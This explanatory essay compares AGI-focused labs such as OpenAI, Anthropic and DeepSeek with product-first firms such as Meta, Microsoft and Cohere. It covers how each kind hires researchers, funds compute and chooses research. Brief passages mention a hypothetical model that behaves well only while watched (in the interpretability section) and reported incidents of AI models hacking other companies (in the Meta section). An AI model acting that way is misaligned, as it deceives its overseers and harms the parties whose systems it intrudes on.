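# AGI as an organising goal: how mission-driven AI labs recruit, fund and direct research, compared with product-first companies

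## The companies, and what separates a mission-driven lab from a product-first one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A handful of companies say they exist to build it or to make its arrival go well. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the best known of them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pursues something close to AGI under another name. Both sell products and describe this as a way to serve their larger purpose. Product-first companies, by contrast, develop advanced AI because it improves what they sell.

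A mission-driven lab is a company that names building AGI, or making it go well, as its purpose and describes products as a means to that. A product-first company chooses research mainly for its value to products, users or customers. Both kinds of company compete for the same researchers and chips, so it matters which way of organising is better at getting and using them, and which is safer.

### What companies mean by AGI

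Companies do not agree on what AGI is. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A model that could answer any exam question but needed a person to direct each step would not meet this definition, because it would not be autonomous.

Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, prefers to treat AGI as a matter of degree. In 2023 its researchers proposed five levels of AGI. The lowest, "Emerging", means roughly matching an unskilled person at non-physical tasks, and the highest means outperforming everyone. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, cites these levels alongside OpenAI's definition.

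The Decoder, relaying a report by The Information, described an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which a system would count as AGI only if it could also generate around $100 billion in returns for early investors. This is an odd test of intelligence, but it gives the contract a measurable criterion.

Anthropic mostly avoids the term "AGI". *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, gives the company's mission as ensuring "that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI". "Transformative" describes the technology's effect on the world and leaves open how closely it resembles a person. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a legal filing made before the company sold shares to the public, uses an even vaguer phrase, committing it to "the responsible development and maintenance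 of advanced AI".

Neither company's mission strictly requires it to build AGI first. Under OpenAI's Charter, the mission is also fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others build safe and beneficial AGI. The Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does.

### Researchers, compute and money

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the state of the art. It needs researchers, compute and money, all of which are hard to get.

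Compute, the chips and data-centre time needed to train and run models, is the main cost of frontier research, which OpenAI's founders had not expected. According to OpenAI (2024), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman planned in 2015 to raise $100 million. In early 2017 the founders began calculating how much compute AGI might take and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a non-profit could raise. The account is partisan, since OpenAI published it in response to a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another founder. But Musk agreed on this point, writing in December 2018 that "even raising several hundred million won't be enough".

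The sums are now far larger than those in the emails. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and expected the company to need more.

Researchers are scarce in a different way, because money cannot quickly produce more of them. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that the best are in extraordinarily short supply, and that competition for them drove some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Part of the reason is probably that the work takes practice. Someone leading a large training run has to decide which of many untested ideas deserves weeks on a very large number of chips, and notice early when the run is going wrong. Only a few companies can afford such runs, so only a few people have ever led one, and the labs publish little of what those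 people learned.

Meeting any one of these needs helps a lab meet the others. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, top researchers say they care deeply about access to computing power, influence over what their employer builds, and freedom to follow their own technical approach. Having chips therefore helps a lab hire, and having famous researchers helps it raise the money for chips. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, start-ups founded by former OpenAI leaders, both raised billions of dollars before they had anything to sell.

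No lab has enough compute for everything its staff would like to do. A chip cannot train the next model while it is being used to serve customers, so every frontier lab that sells something has to keep deciding how to divide its compute between the two.

### How OpenAI acquired products, and Anthropic's founders left

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Brockman and Sutskever said at the time, in *The OpenAI Mission*, that the new structure would let OpenAI raise more capital for its attempt to build safe AGI. It began selling access to its models in 2020 and released ChatGPT in 2022. In October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The non-profit kept control and a 26% stake, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.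 By June 2026 OpenAI had recently launched an advertising business and had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, the latter reported in CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026). MediaPost's *OpenAI Files IPO, Eyes Ad Tools Powered By General Intelligence* (2026) expected the listing to put pressure on the advertising business. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left in December 2020, and 14 other researchers, including his sister Daniela, eventually joined him at Anthropic, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm. By his account, the group believed that models would keep improving with more compute, but that compute alone would not give them good values. They founded Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic also came to sell products, and it went public in November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic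 shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

### Telling the two apart

To tell which type a company is, it helps to ask what its products are for, who decides where compute goes, and what it would still fund if it earned nothing. Having products does not distinguish the two types, because both companies now have large businesses.

A mission-driven lab uses its products to fund research. Askell and Carlsmith call Claude's commercial success central to Anthropic's mission because it allows the company to research frontier models and have more influence on policy and industry norms. A product-first company does research to support its products and has to justify that research by what it does for them.

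OpenAI is harder to classify on this point. Its mission covers who benefits from AGI as well as building it, so releasing ChatGPT to the public can itself count as carrying out the mission. OpenAI made this argument in 2024, citing the hundreds of millions of people using the free version. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) likewise treats products as a way to empower people. This view is coherent, but almost any popular product would fit a mission that broad.

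The allocation of compute is more revealing, since a training run and a product launch may need the same chips. Research leaders should usually get priority in a mission-driven lab, while in a product-first company it should go to product managers or the customers whose demand they are trying to meet. The mission-driven labs have written rules to this effect. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's careers page in 2023 declared projects that do not contribute to AGI "out of scope". Anthropic's list of company values, on its page *Making AI systems you can rely on*, makes the mission "the final arbiter in our decisions". Outsiders seldom learn whether disputes are settled according to these rules.

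A company's compute purchases are easier to see from outside. Altman concedes that it looks weird to buy huge amounts "while our revenue is relatively small", and attributes it to a belief in universal prosperity. Google and Meta have also built data centres well ahead of their income from AI, which weakens such spending as evidence of a mission.

For several years, OpenAI had no customers and donors paid for its research. Today Safe Superintelligence comes closest to that position. It describes itself as having "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). It promises staff that product cycles won't distract them. At the other extreme, Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses and governments, would have little reason to pursue research that no customer would ever use.

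### Where the companies stand

Most companies give mixed answers, so the two types are better seen as ends of a scale. The table lists companies from most mission-driven to most product-first, as of late 2026. The order is a judgement, and several of the middle rows could change places.

| Company | Stated aim | What pays for the research | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | A safe superintelligence and nothing else | Investors | Mission-driven end |
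| Anthropic | A safe transition through transformative AI | Sales of Claude, investors | Mission-driven, with a large business |
| OpenAI | AGI that benefits all of humanity | ChatGPT, business sales, advertising, investors | Mission-driven, with products inside the mission |
| DeepSeek | AGI | Initially High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind it | Mission-driven, by its founder's account |
| Google DeepMind | AI that benefits humanity, including AGI | Alphabet, mainly from advertising | Middle: a mission-led lab with a product-first owner |
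| xAI, within SpaceX | Understanding the universe | SpaceX, and sales of its Grok models | Middle |
| Thinking Machines | Capable AI that people can understand and adapt | Investors, and a tool for customising models | Middle |
| Meta | "Personal superintelligence" for everyone | Advertising | Product-first, with a superintelligence unit |
| Microsoft | Superintelligence that stays under human control | Software and cloud services | Product-first, with a superintelligence team |
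| Cohere | AI that organisations can put to work | Business and government customers | Product-first end |

Google DeepMind is the hardest company to classify. Its founders started it in 2010 with the aim of solving intelligence, and Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, bought it in 2014. For years it was chiefly a research laboratory, but it now also builds the Gemini models used in Google's products. A researcher there may see Search as a way to fund AGI, while an Alphabet shareholder may see DeepMind as the department that keeps Search competitive. Both descriptions fit, and in practice what matters is which view is held by the people who allocate the computing chips.

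A rich parent company can thus provide the money that other labs get from products. OpenAI nearly took this route. In February 2018 Musk forwarded the other founders an email proposing that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", and said this was exactly right. They refused, and he left. His later AI company, xAI, is now part of SpaceX, which is a similar arrangement.

Meta shows the reverse combination. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says the company's aim is superintelligence, and Meta has spent heavily on recruiting researchers to a unit under Alexandr Wang. But he presents superintelligence as something Meta will deliver to its users, and the company's existing business is holding those users' attention and selling advertising against it. By the test of what a product is for, Meta remains product-first. Axios notes that several of the unit's prized recruits soon left, some of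 them for OpenAI, but Google and Thinking Machines have had similar departures, so these are weak evidence of Meta's type. Microsoft is in a similar position to Meta, except that it also owns roughly 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, which gives it a large stake in OpenAI's mission.

Commercial and mission-driven reasoning can also lead to the same research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making "closing the loop", which means using AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems, the core of its business plan. On his reading, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A company with no mission that believed the same thing would pursue the same research, so a lab's research agenda does not always show whether it is mission-driven or product-first.

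The labels therefore rest largely on how companies describe themselves to people whose money or labour they want. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was trying, in its filing, to claim a big mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. That would be sensible in a document that both investors and staff will read.

Companies can also rewrite their descriptions of themselves. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles Altman published in April 2026 focus more on the present and less on a future AGI than the 2018 Charter did. The wording of the mission itself has changed too. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as explaining that the words and the approach changed to serve the same goal. But Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of non-profit accountability, warned that because neither the OpenAI Foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety,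 it will be hard to hold either board to account for it.

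## The case for organising a company around AGI

The people who run mission-driven labs start from the belief that the stakes are high. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) compares the likely impact of AI to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions, and states that it could begin within a decade. It adds that nobody yet knows how to train very powerful systems to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. Anyone who believes both claims will consider most other research careers less important, and will want to know where this work is best done.

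OpenAI and Anthropic both gave safety reasons for building a company that trains frontier models. OpenAI argued in its Charter that policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough, and that it had to be at the cutting edge itself. Anthropic argued that some of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers confined to small models could therefore neither study those problems nor try those methods. Anthropic concluded that the research needed an institution that could work with large models and put safety first.

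DeepSeek is organised in a similar way, but without the worry about safety or the stakes for humanity. Its mission statement mentions neither and refers only to "unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity", according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of a July 2024 interview with the founder, Liang Wenfeng. A year earlier, in 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), Liang said his hedge fund was moving into the field because AGI was probably one of the hardest things its team could do next.

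None of this shows that a company organised around AGI will do better work than one organised around products. For that, the case rests on four claims about people and management:

- Researchers will join for the goal when pay alone would not draw them.
- They will stay for it when someone offers them more.
- Staff who disagree about what to work on can settle the matter by asking what serves the goal.
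- Managers can use the goal to justify long bets that no product plan would include.

A lab could be right about some of these claims and wrong about others. For example, its mission might help it recruit very well, but it might then spend years arguing about what the mission requires.

### Joining for the goal

Safe Superintelligence calls itself the first "straight-shot" lab, meaning it intends to go directly to superintelligence without selling lesser systems on the way. Its founding statement, which Fortune (2024) covered that June, describes superintelligence as "our mission, our name, and our entire product roadmap". The founders plan to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and they say their business model protects both safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure. In the statement, they invite engineers to do their "life's work" but do not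 mention pay.

Organising a company around AGI makes commercial sense because it lets a lab offer researchers freedom from product cycles. A richer company can beat any salary the lab offers, but it cannot match that freedom without neglecting its own products. Meta, for example, could pay a researcher ten times as much and still be unable to promise that they would never be asked to help with Instagram.

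When an interviewer asked how DeepSeek could remain the first choice of talented people while avoiding publicity, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered that the best of them are most drawn to the world's toughest challenges. He hires for passion and curiosity, and says many of his staff want to do research more than they want to make money. Most of the people behind DeepSeek's V2 model were recent graduates or doctoral students, and none had returned to China from overseas. Liang also treats open publication as a kind of reward, since technical people enjoy seeing others build on their work.

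The claim that an AGI mission attracts researchers requires that some of them accept a worse offer to work on AGI. Good people joining mission-driven labs doesn't establish this, because these labs also offer plenty of compute, strong colleagues and often a great deal of money. At DeepSeek, anyone with an idea can use the training cluster without asking permission, which would appeal even to a researcher with no interest in AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, credits the difficulty of the problems, but if that is what attracts people, a product-first company with equally hard problems and equally open access to chips could hire them too.

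OpenAI has used its mission in recruiting, introducing a careers event as being about "the most mission-driven AI lab in the world". Recruiters presumably have some idea of what appeals to candidates, but the line is easy to use, so it is weak evidence that anyone took a pay cut for the mission.

### Staying for the goal: Altman's memo

In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg was hiring for Meta's new superintelligence unit, and OpenAI was one of the main companies he tried to recruit from. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that some of the offers included signing bonuses of $100 million, a figure Meta disputed internally. Nolan (2025) reported in *Sam Altman scoffs at Mark Zuckerberg’s AI recruitment drive* that the first hires included Trapit Bansal, a co-creator of OpenAI's o-series models, and Shengjia Zhao, who had led OpenAI's work on synthetic data.

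Meta's list became public on Monday 30 June. The same day, Altman wrote to OpenAI's staff on Slack, in a message that Wired obtained and other outlets quoted. He wrote that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", a line that became famous and that Wilkins quotes in *Behind the Scenes, Sam Altman Is Absolutely Furious*. He called Meta's behaviour "somewhat distasteful" and predicted that it would cause deep cultural problems. He conceded that Meta had hired a few great people, but said it had failed to get its first choices and had gone "quite far down their list".

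The slogan rests on a distinction between pursuing AGI as an end and pursuing it as a means to something else. Altman wrote that other companies care about AGI more "as an instrumental goal to some other mission", while for OpenAI it "is our top thing, and always will be". If Meta wants AGI in order to keep people on its social networks, it has reason to drop the project as soon as something else would do that better. A researcher planning five years of work needs to know whether the employer will keep paying for it. Altman said OpenAI would still be there after Meta had moved on to its "next flavor of the week". Meta's history gives him some support. Jackson (2025), in *Sam Altman Slams Meta’s Hiring Tactics as ‘Distasteful’*, notes that the company renamed itself in 2021 to mark its commitment to virtual reality.

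The distinction is less clear than Altman suggested. Under OpenAI's Charter, AGI is a means of benefiting everyone, which is why OpenAI could promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival. A company that saw building AGI as an end in itself would have had no reason to promise this. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI dropped the promise in its new principles of April 2026.

Altman also wrote that he was proud of how mission-oriented the whole industry was. This weakens the argument as a reason to stay at OpenAI in particular, because an employee committed to the mission who comes to believe that Anthropic serves it better should leave for Anthropic.

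The obvious objection to Altman's memo is that it also appeals to money. He told staff that OpenAI was reviewing pay across its research organisation and that its stock had "much, much more upside" than Meta's. Jackson remarks that cash seems to count as mercenary when Meta offers it but as part of the mission when OpenAI does. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button* calls the pay review a "stunning admission" that the mission may no longer be enough. Quartz adds that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, spoke of "recalibrating comp" and making last-minute counteroffers. OpenAI's tone about money had also changed. According to The Decoder, it described itself in 2023 as limiting financial returns to employees and investors.

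The pay review weakens the case for mission-driven labs less than these writers suppose. The claim is that such a lab can keep researchers for less than the highest outside bid, even though they care about money. That can be true even if the lab has to raise pay to narrow the gap. Altman also wanted the review to be fair to everyone and not only to "people who Meta happened to target". A manager who sees staff as colleagues in a common project has good reason to want that, because giving raises only to those with outside offers encourages everyone else to seek one.

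The remark about stock is more damaging because it implies that staying at OpenAI will probably pay better than leaving, so a researcher who cared only about money should stay too. Belief in the mission makes it even harder to separate commitment from financial interest, because someone convinced that OpenAI will build AGI first will also expect its shares to become enormously valuable. The most devoted employees may therefore also be the ones who expect to become richest.

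A fair test would involve finding people who stayed even though they expected to lose money by staying, preferably after their shares had vested and they could leave without forfeiting them. It would also compare labs with similar pay and growth. Even then, loyalty to a team or manager could be hard to distinguish from loyalty to a goal.

Even Safe Superintelligence, the purest example of a mission-driven lab, lost its chief executive, Daniel Gross, to Meta that same week. Ilya Sutskever, who took over from him, confirmed that companies had shown interest in buying the lab but said it was "focused on seeing our work through". His refusal is better evidence of commitment than the memo, since a sale would presumably have made him a lot of money. At DeepSeek, Liang seems not to have relied on the mission alone to keep his staff. GMT8 Press' *China’s DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in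 First External Fundraise* relays an unverified report that he required investors to promise not to recruit them.

### Settling disputes over what to work on

When a lab has too few chips to pursue every good idea, a shared goal is supposed to help staff choose among them. OpenAI tried to put such a goal in writing in the autumn of 2023. Semafor's *OpenAI has quietly changed its ‘core values’* reported that the careers page had previously listed six qualities, including "Audacious" and "Thoughtful". These could not settle many disagreements, since both sides of an argument may be thoughtful. The new list put "AGI focus" first, with the "out of scope" rule attached.

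The other items in OpenAI's *Core values* make the rule harder to apply. One is that staff should "make something people love". An engineer who wants to improve ChatGPT can cite that, and can add that ChatGPT pays for the next training run. It is hard to lose an argument under a rule this permissive, so the rule does little to settle disputes.

Liang has given clearer examples of refusals. Most come from a four-hour meeting with investors in May 2026, a transcript of which leaked in July. DeepSeek has not confirmed the recording, but its reaction suggests that the leak was serious. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that the company suspended its next funding round days after remarks widely attributed to Liang spread online.

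Liang reportedly spends a good deal of effort rejecting possible products and research. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts AGI research ahead of products and commercial growth* (2026) describes him as uninterested in competing for consumer traffic or business revenue. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that DeepSeek deliberately left many existing products unimproved and at one point considered closing its consumer products. He also rules out research on world models, which learn to simulate an environment, because he considers them irrelevant to reaching higher intelligence, though many researchers elsewhere would disagree.

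DeepSeek can make these refusals because it uses a much narrower test than "does it help with AGI?". In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, Liang says that the next model should first be useful to DeepSeek, so that staff can build the version after it faster, and that usefulness to customers is a bonus. Engineers can apply this test to specific products. A coding agent passes because DeepSeek's own researchers write code, while an agent for doctors can wait. DeepSeek treats hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, as a product problem that it will fix but not prioritise.

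Liang expects people who share a goal to need less supervision. Required tasks should take no more than half of a researcher's time, and researchers can spend the rest on whatever interests them if compute is available. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek has no formal performance targets and generally no overtime. But if an idea looks promising, management steps in and assigns people and chips to it.

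A shared goal may also persuade talented people to do boring work. Liang told the investors that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, which means preparing by hand the examples that models learn from. OpenAI warns in its list of values that building something exceptional takes hard work, "often on unglamorous stuff". Highly trained people do not usually enjoy such work, but they are probably more willing to do it if they can see how it leads to something they want.

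People who agree on pursuing AGI can still disagree about how to reach it. Liang admitted in 2024 that there was no single view of the route even inside DeepSeek, which was then betting on three directions: mathematics and code, models that handle images and other media, and language itself. The goal was enough to rule out building a shopping app, but his staff also needed a theory of how intelligence develops to decide how to divide chips between mathematics and images. That theory probably influenced their research decisions more than the goal did.

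Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude is evidence that an AGI goal can change a company's decisions. Anthropic trained the first version in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company began deploying Claude only after the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. A product-first company with a working chatbot and no competitors would very likely have launched. This account is Anthropic's own, and outsiders cannot see what else went into the decision, but it describes a real sacrifice rather than just stated priorities.

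### Bets that a product plan would not include

Some research takes years to show results, and nobody can say in advance what it will be good for. A company trying to build AGI can judge such research by whether it might remove an obstacle to AGI, while a product manager has to ask which customers want it and when they will pay.

Anthropic's mission gave it a reason to pursue mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithms a neural network has learned, when few customers were asking for it. In 2023, when the method had succeeded mainly on small language models, Anthropic called it "a big, risky bet". A future model that passes every test of its behaviour may be safe, or it may have learned to behave well only while people are watching. More tests of the same kind would not distinguish the two, but looking inside the model might.

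DeepSeek, for example, changed the basic design of its models. Most Chinese companies were building on the structure of Llama, Meta's openly available model, which Liang agreed was reasonable for anyone who wanted to ship applications quickly. But he wanted to achieve more with limited resources. He estimated that the best Chinese models needed about four times the compute of the best foreign ones: twice as much because of weaker design and training, and double that again because they learned less from the same data. One young researcher became interested in redesigning attention, the part of a model that relates each word to the others, and a team spent months getting the idea to work. The new design cut memory use to 5–13% of the usual amount.

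It also made DeepSeek's V2 so cheap to run that the company could charge about a seventieth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-4 Turbo and still make a small profit, which set off a price war in China. Liang can fairly say that product-focused companies had passed up an excellent product improvement. But the case shows the value of a long horizon more clearly than the value of AGI as a goal, because a patient product-first company would also have had every reason to fund work that lowered its costs.

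DeepMind made the most famous bets of this kind. 新智元's *诺奖得主Hassabis，也要走了* (2026), a Chinese account of the lab's recent troubles, describes DeepMind's old method as picking a problem that had gone unsolved for fifty years and putting all its resources into it. This was slow and expensive and brought in no revenue, but it produced AlphaFold, the protein-structure system for which Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. He ideally wanted the last stage of AGI development to resemble CERN, the physics laboratory where scientists from many countries work together.

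To establish the claim, we would also need to know about the failures. AlphaFold is famous because it worked, and a company that funded twenty such projects and got one AlphaFold might or might not have spent its money well. We would also need evidence that product-first companies don't make these bets. Google made most of its money from advertising when its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

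Even a well-justified bet needs funding. Hassabis disliked raising money. According to ChinaTalk, which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography, Larry Page of Google told him he could spend the best years of his career gathering resources on Google's scale, or use Google's and start at once. Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google, but later complained that he had become just another employee to headquarters. According to 新智元, Google rejected a plan to restore DeepMind's independence because AI had become too important to its search and cloud businesses.

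In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Hassabis would concentrate on AGI strategy and scientific uses of AI, while his successor would run the Gemini models and report to Google's chief executive. Hassabis told staff he believed AGI was close.

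Liang thinks he can avoid this outcome. When DeepSeek first took outside money, in 2026, he supplied 40% of the 50 billion yuan himself. An investor asked how he would balance pure research against the demands of the capital markets, and he replied, "we want it all". He argued that many great companies had pursued something beyond profit and had been better at business because of it. His fallback, if technical progress stopped, was to put all of DeepSeek's effort into selling access to its existing models.

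## The case for putting products first, and the objections to AGI as a goal

Liang's fallback, selling access to the models DeepSeek already has, is roughly where a product-first company starts. Its managers expect to learn from customers what AI is good for, and they expect that having to earn money will stop them from wasting it. Some also say that a technology does little good until ordinary people can use it. Cohere, Meta and Microsoft all hold some version of this view, though Meta and Microsoft now say they are building superintelligence as well.

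### What customers teach a company

Cohere is the bluntest of the three about AGI. Saurabh Baji, its head of engineering, told Analytics India Magazine that the company focuses on what helps businesses today "rather than pursuing abstract concepts like AGI". Nick Frosst, a co-founder, told CNBC (2025) that he constantly meets with health-care, banking and IT companies, which ask him how to automate payroll, research and fraud detection securely.

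Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, co-invented the transformer, so he knows the technology as well as most people pursuing AGI. *Meet Cohere, Canada’s AI ‘underdog’ that could soon be worth $5 billion* (Goldman, 2024) describes him as wanting to dominate the market for business AI. He told Konrad (2025), in *Cohere CEO Aidan Gomez On The Big AI Launch You Missed*, that privacy is the most underrated bottleneck to AI adoption. Cohere had just spent 18 months building North, a platform for AI agents. If Gomez is right, a much cleverer model would be no use to a bank that cannot let its records leave its own computers. A lab aiming at AGI would have no particular reason to work on that problem.

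Meta can measure what billions of people do, which gives it clearer feedback than researchers get from most tests of general intelligence. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg said that a new model for choosing advertisements had raised conversions (purchases and other actions that follow an ad) by about 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook.

On the same call, Zuckerberg explained the limits of this method. Hundreds or thousands of people can work on Instagram's ranking system at once because each can test a change without understanding the whole system. For superintelligence research, he wanted "the smallest group that can hold the whole thing in their head", so Meta organised its new lab differently from its product teams.

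He also used this in recruiting. Meta offered very high pay, small teams and a lot of compute. According to Windows Central's *Mark Zuckerberg says OpenAI and Anthropic researchers are flocking to Meta's AI*, he said recruits ask for as few people reporting to them as possible and as many GPUs, the chips that train AI models. He called having the most compute per researcher a strategic advantage. A mission-driven lab with enough money could offer all of this. In his pitch, only the promise that a researcher's work will reach billions of people depends on Meta's products.

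Customers are also better at asking for improvements to things they know than at asking for something new. ChatGPT, for example, did not come from a careful product plan, and its success surprised OpenAI, according to *AI Generated Business* (2024), the journalist Brian Merchant's report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. Google had a larger product business and much of the same technology, but it missed the most important product because it held back from releasing a similar chatbot, partly for fear of bad press. But OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free preview to get users' feedback, and it learned how much people wanted a chatbot only by releasing one.

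### Whether revenue imposes discipline

A company that pays for research out of sales has a reason to notice when the research is not worth its cost. In July 2025 Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, told investors that returns on AI for advertising and recommendations were strong and that Meta could measure them well. She did not expect generative AI to bring in meaningful revenue that year or the next. Zuckerberg thought this delay was normal, since Meta usually builds a product, gets it to billions of people and only then works on making money from it.

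Li expected generative AI to be the main reason for Meta's higher capital spending in 2026, so the company's discipline is weakest where its spending is growing fastest. Meta's accounts show how much freedom a profitable business can give a company. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, its quarterly revenue rose from $47.5 billion to $60.8 billion. Its capital spending rose from $17.0 billion to $31.1 billion, and its free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, fell from $8.5 billion to $784 million, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). The next quarter was similar, with capital spending nearly double that of a year earlier, according to Gerut's *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026).

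Shareholders can object to this, but Zuckerberg controls the company. A lab that loses money has to persuade investors again each time it runs short, so it may face a stricter check than a company with a successful advertising business. The need for revenue probably constrains Cohere more than Meta, because Cohere has no older business that could pay for a long, unsuccessful bet.

Meta can fairly reply that the spending is helping its existing business. On the 2026 call, Li credited improvements to several advertising models with a 15.7% increase in conversions on Facebook. That result justifies research on better advertising models, and perhaps on language models that understand posts and users, but it is much less useful for deciding how many billions Meta should spend on superintelligence.

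### Who gets to use it

Zuckerberg's main argument for Meta's approach is that it would give everyone a superintelligence to use for their own purposes. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter published in July 2025, he wrote that others in the industry instead want to direct superintelligence centrally "towards automating all valuable work", after which humanity would live on a dole. He named nobody, but the phrase resembles the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter.

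He set out the reasoning at length in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. People want different things, he argued, so a single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values over others' and could not be benevolent to everyone. He preferred a world with many AI agents, each working for its own user and keeping the others in check. For example, a person with the only superintelligent lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose, but courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. On this view, the most dangerous thing a lab could do is train a powerful model and keep it for itself.

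The lawyer example works because both sides in a lawsuit can use similar tools. But someone planning to release a pathogen needs to succeed only once, while defenders need vaccines, factories and time. Zuckerberg partly accepts this and proposes controls on dangerous materials and faster approval of treatments. Jeremy Daly, a blogger, objected that Zuckerberg offers a false choice between control by an elite and distribution by Meta, when governments could also regulate high-risk uses, require audits or make companies liable for harm.

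Zuckerberg makes an even stronger claim about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He argues that people will not trust agents that act against their interests, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising Meta's agents, the company will have solved alignment with those people's interests. But people often use products without knowing the effects on them. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) noted that Meta's policies allow it to train its AI on nearly every interaction with the service, although it had recently added an incognito mode. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, pointed in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) to incidents in which AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable.

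Meta is also less distinctive than Zuckerberg suggests. In July 2026 he told investors that it was the only major company whose primary goal was to put superintelligence directly into people's hands, but OpenAI has long cited the free version of ChatGPT as part of its mission. On the same call, he also described a large opportunity to sell models, agents and possibly compute to businesses. PPC Land observed that his August letter never mentions advertising, which had brought in $59.4 billion of Meta's $60.8 billion in revenue the quarter before. An agent that advertisers pay for has to serve both users and advertisers, whose interests will sometimes conflict.

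The letter does limit Zuckerberg's own authority a little. He said Meta would let its independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check whether each release met them. He also accepted that any lab that does not devote substantial compute to AI that improves itself will fall behind. He proposed building enough compute that most of it could still go towards people's own goals. Meta, which began with social networks, has therefore arrived at much the same research programme as the labs it criticises.

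### Microsoft's narrower aim

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, runs Microsoft's AI division. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI had limited what he could do there. After the two companies renegotiated it, he announced a superintelligence team in November 2025.

In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) argued for "domain-specific superintelligence" that would bring practical benefits to billions of people and remain subordinate to them. He contrasted this with a system that could improve itself without end, for whatever purpose it arrived at. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that medicine was his team's primary focus, according to a summary of the interview by Stellar Moments, *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft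 AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026). A system that diagnosed diseases better than any doctor would not need to run a company or design its own successor. Researchers could also tell fairly precisely whether they had built it.

Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that Microsoft would put human control first, even if that made its AI less capable than it could be. Suleyman gave Bloomberg (2025) a commercial reason for being careful: 90% of S&P 500 companies use Microsoft for email and other everyday work, and they trust it because it has been careful in the past. This is a sensible reason for a product-first company to be cautious, but it would become less persuasive if those customers started leaving for a competitor with a much better model.

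### Six traps

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody should treat AGI as a goal at all. Its 16 authors include researchers at universities, non-profits and Google. The paper describes six "traps" that lead a field to choose poor goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes each of them worse.

They call the first the "Illusion of Consensus", in which people who use the same word assume they want the same thing. Even within OpenAI, the Charter and the company's reported agreement with Microsoft set different tests for AGI.

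"Supercharging Bad Science" happens when a goal is too vague for anyone to disprove a claim of progress. In one cited example, researchers presented a model's ability to link objects with their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination". That claim needs an account of human imagination and a test of whether the model has it.

A field is "Presuming Value-Neutrality" when it treats a choice about values as a technical matter. Defining intelligence requires someone to decide which abilities count, and different societies value different ones. Some researchers have nonetheless tried to define a "universal intelligence" that would apply to any system.

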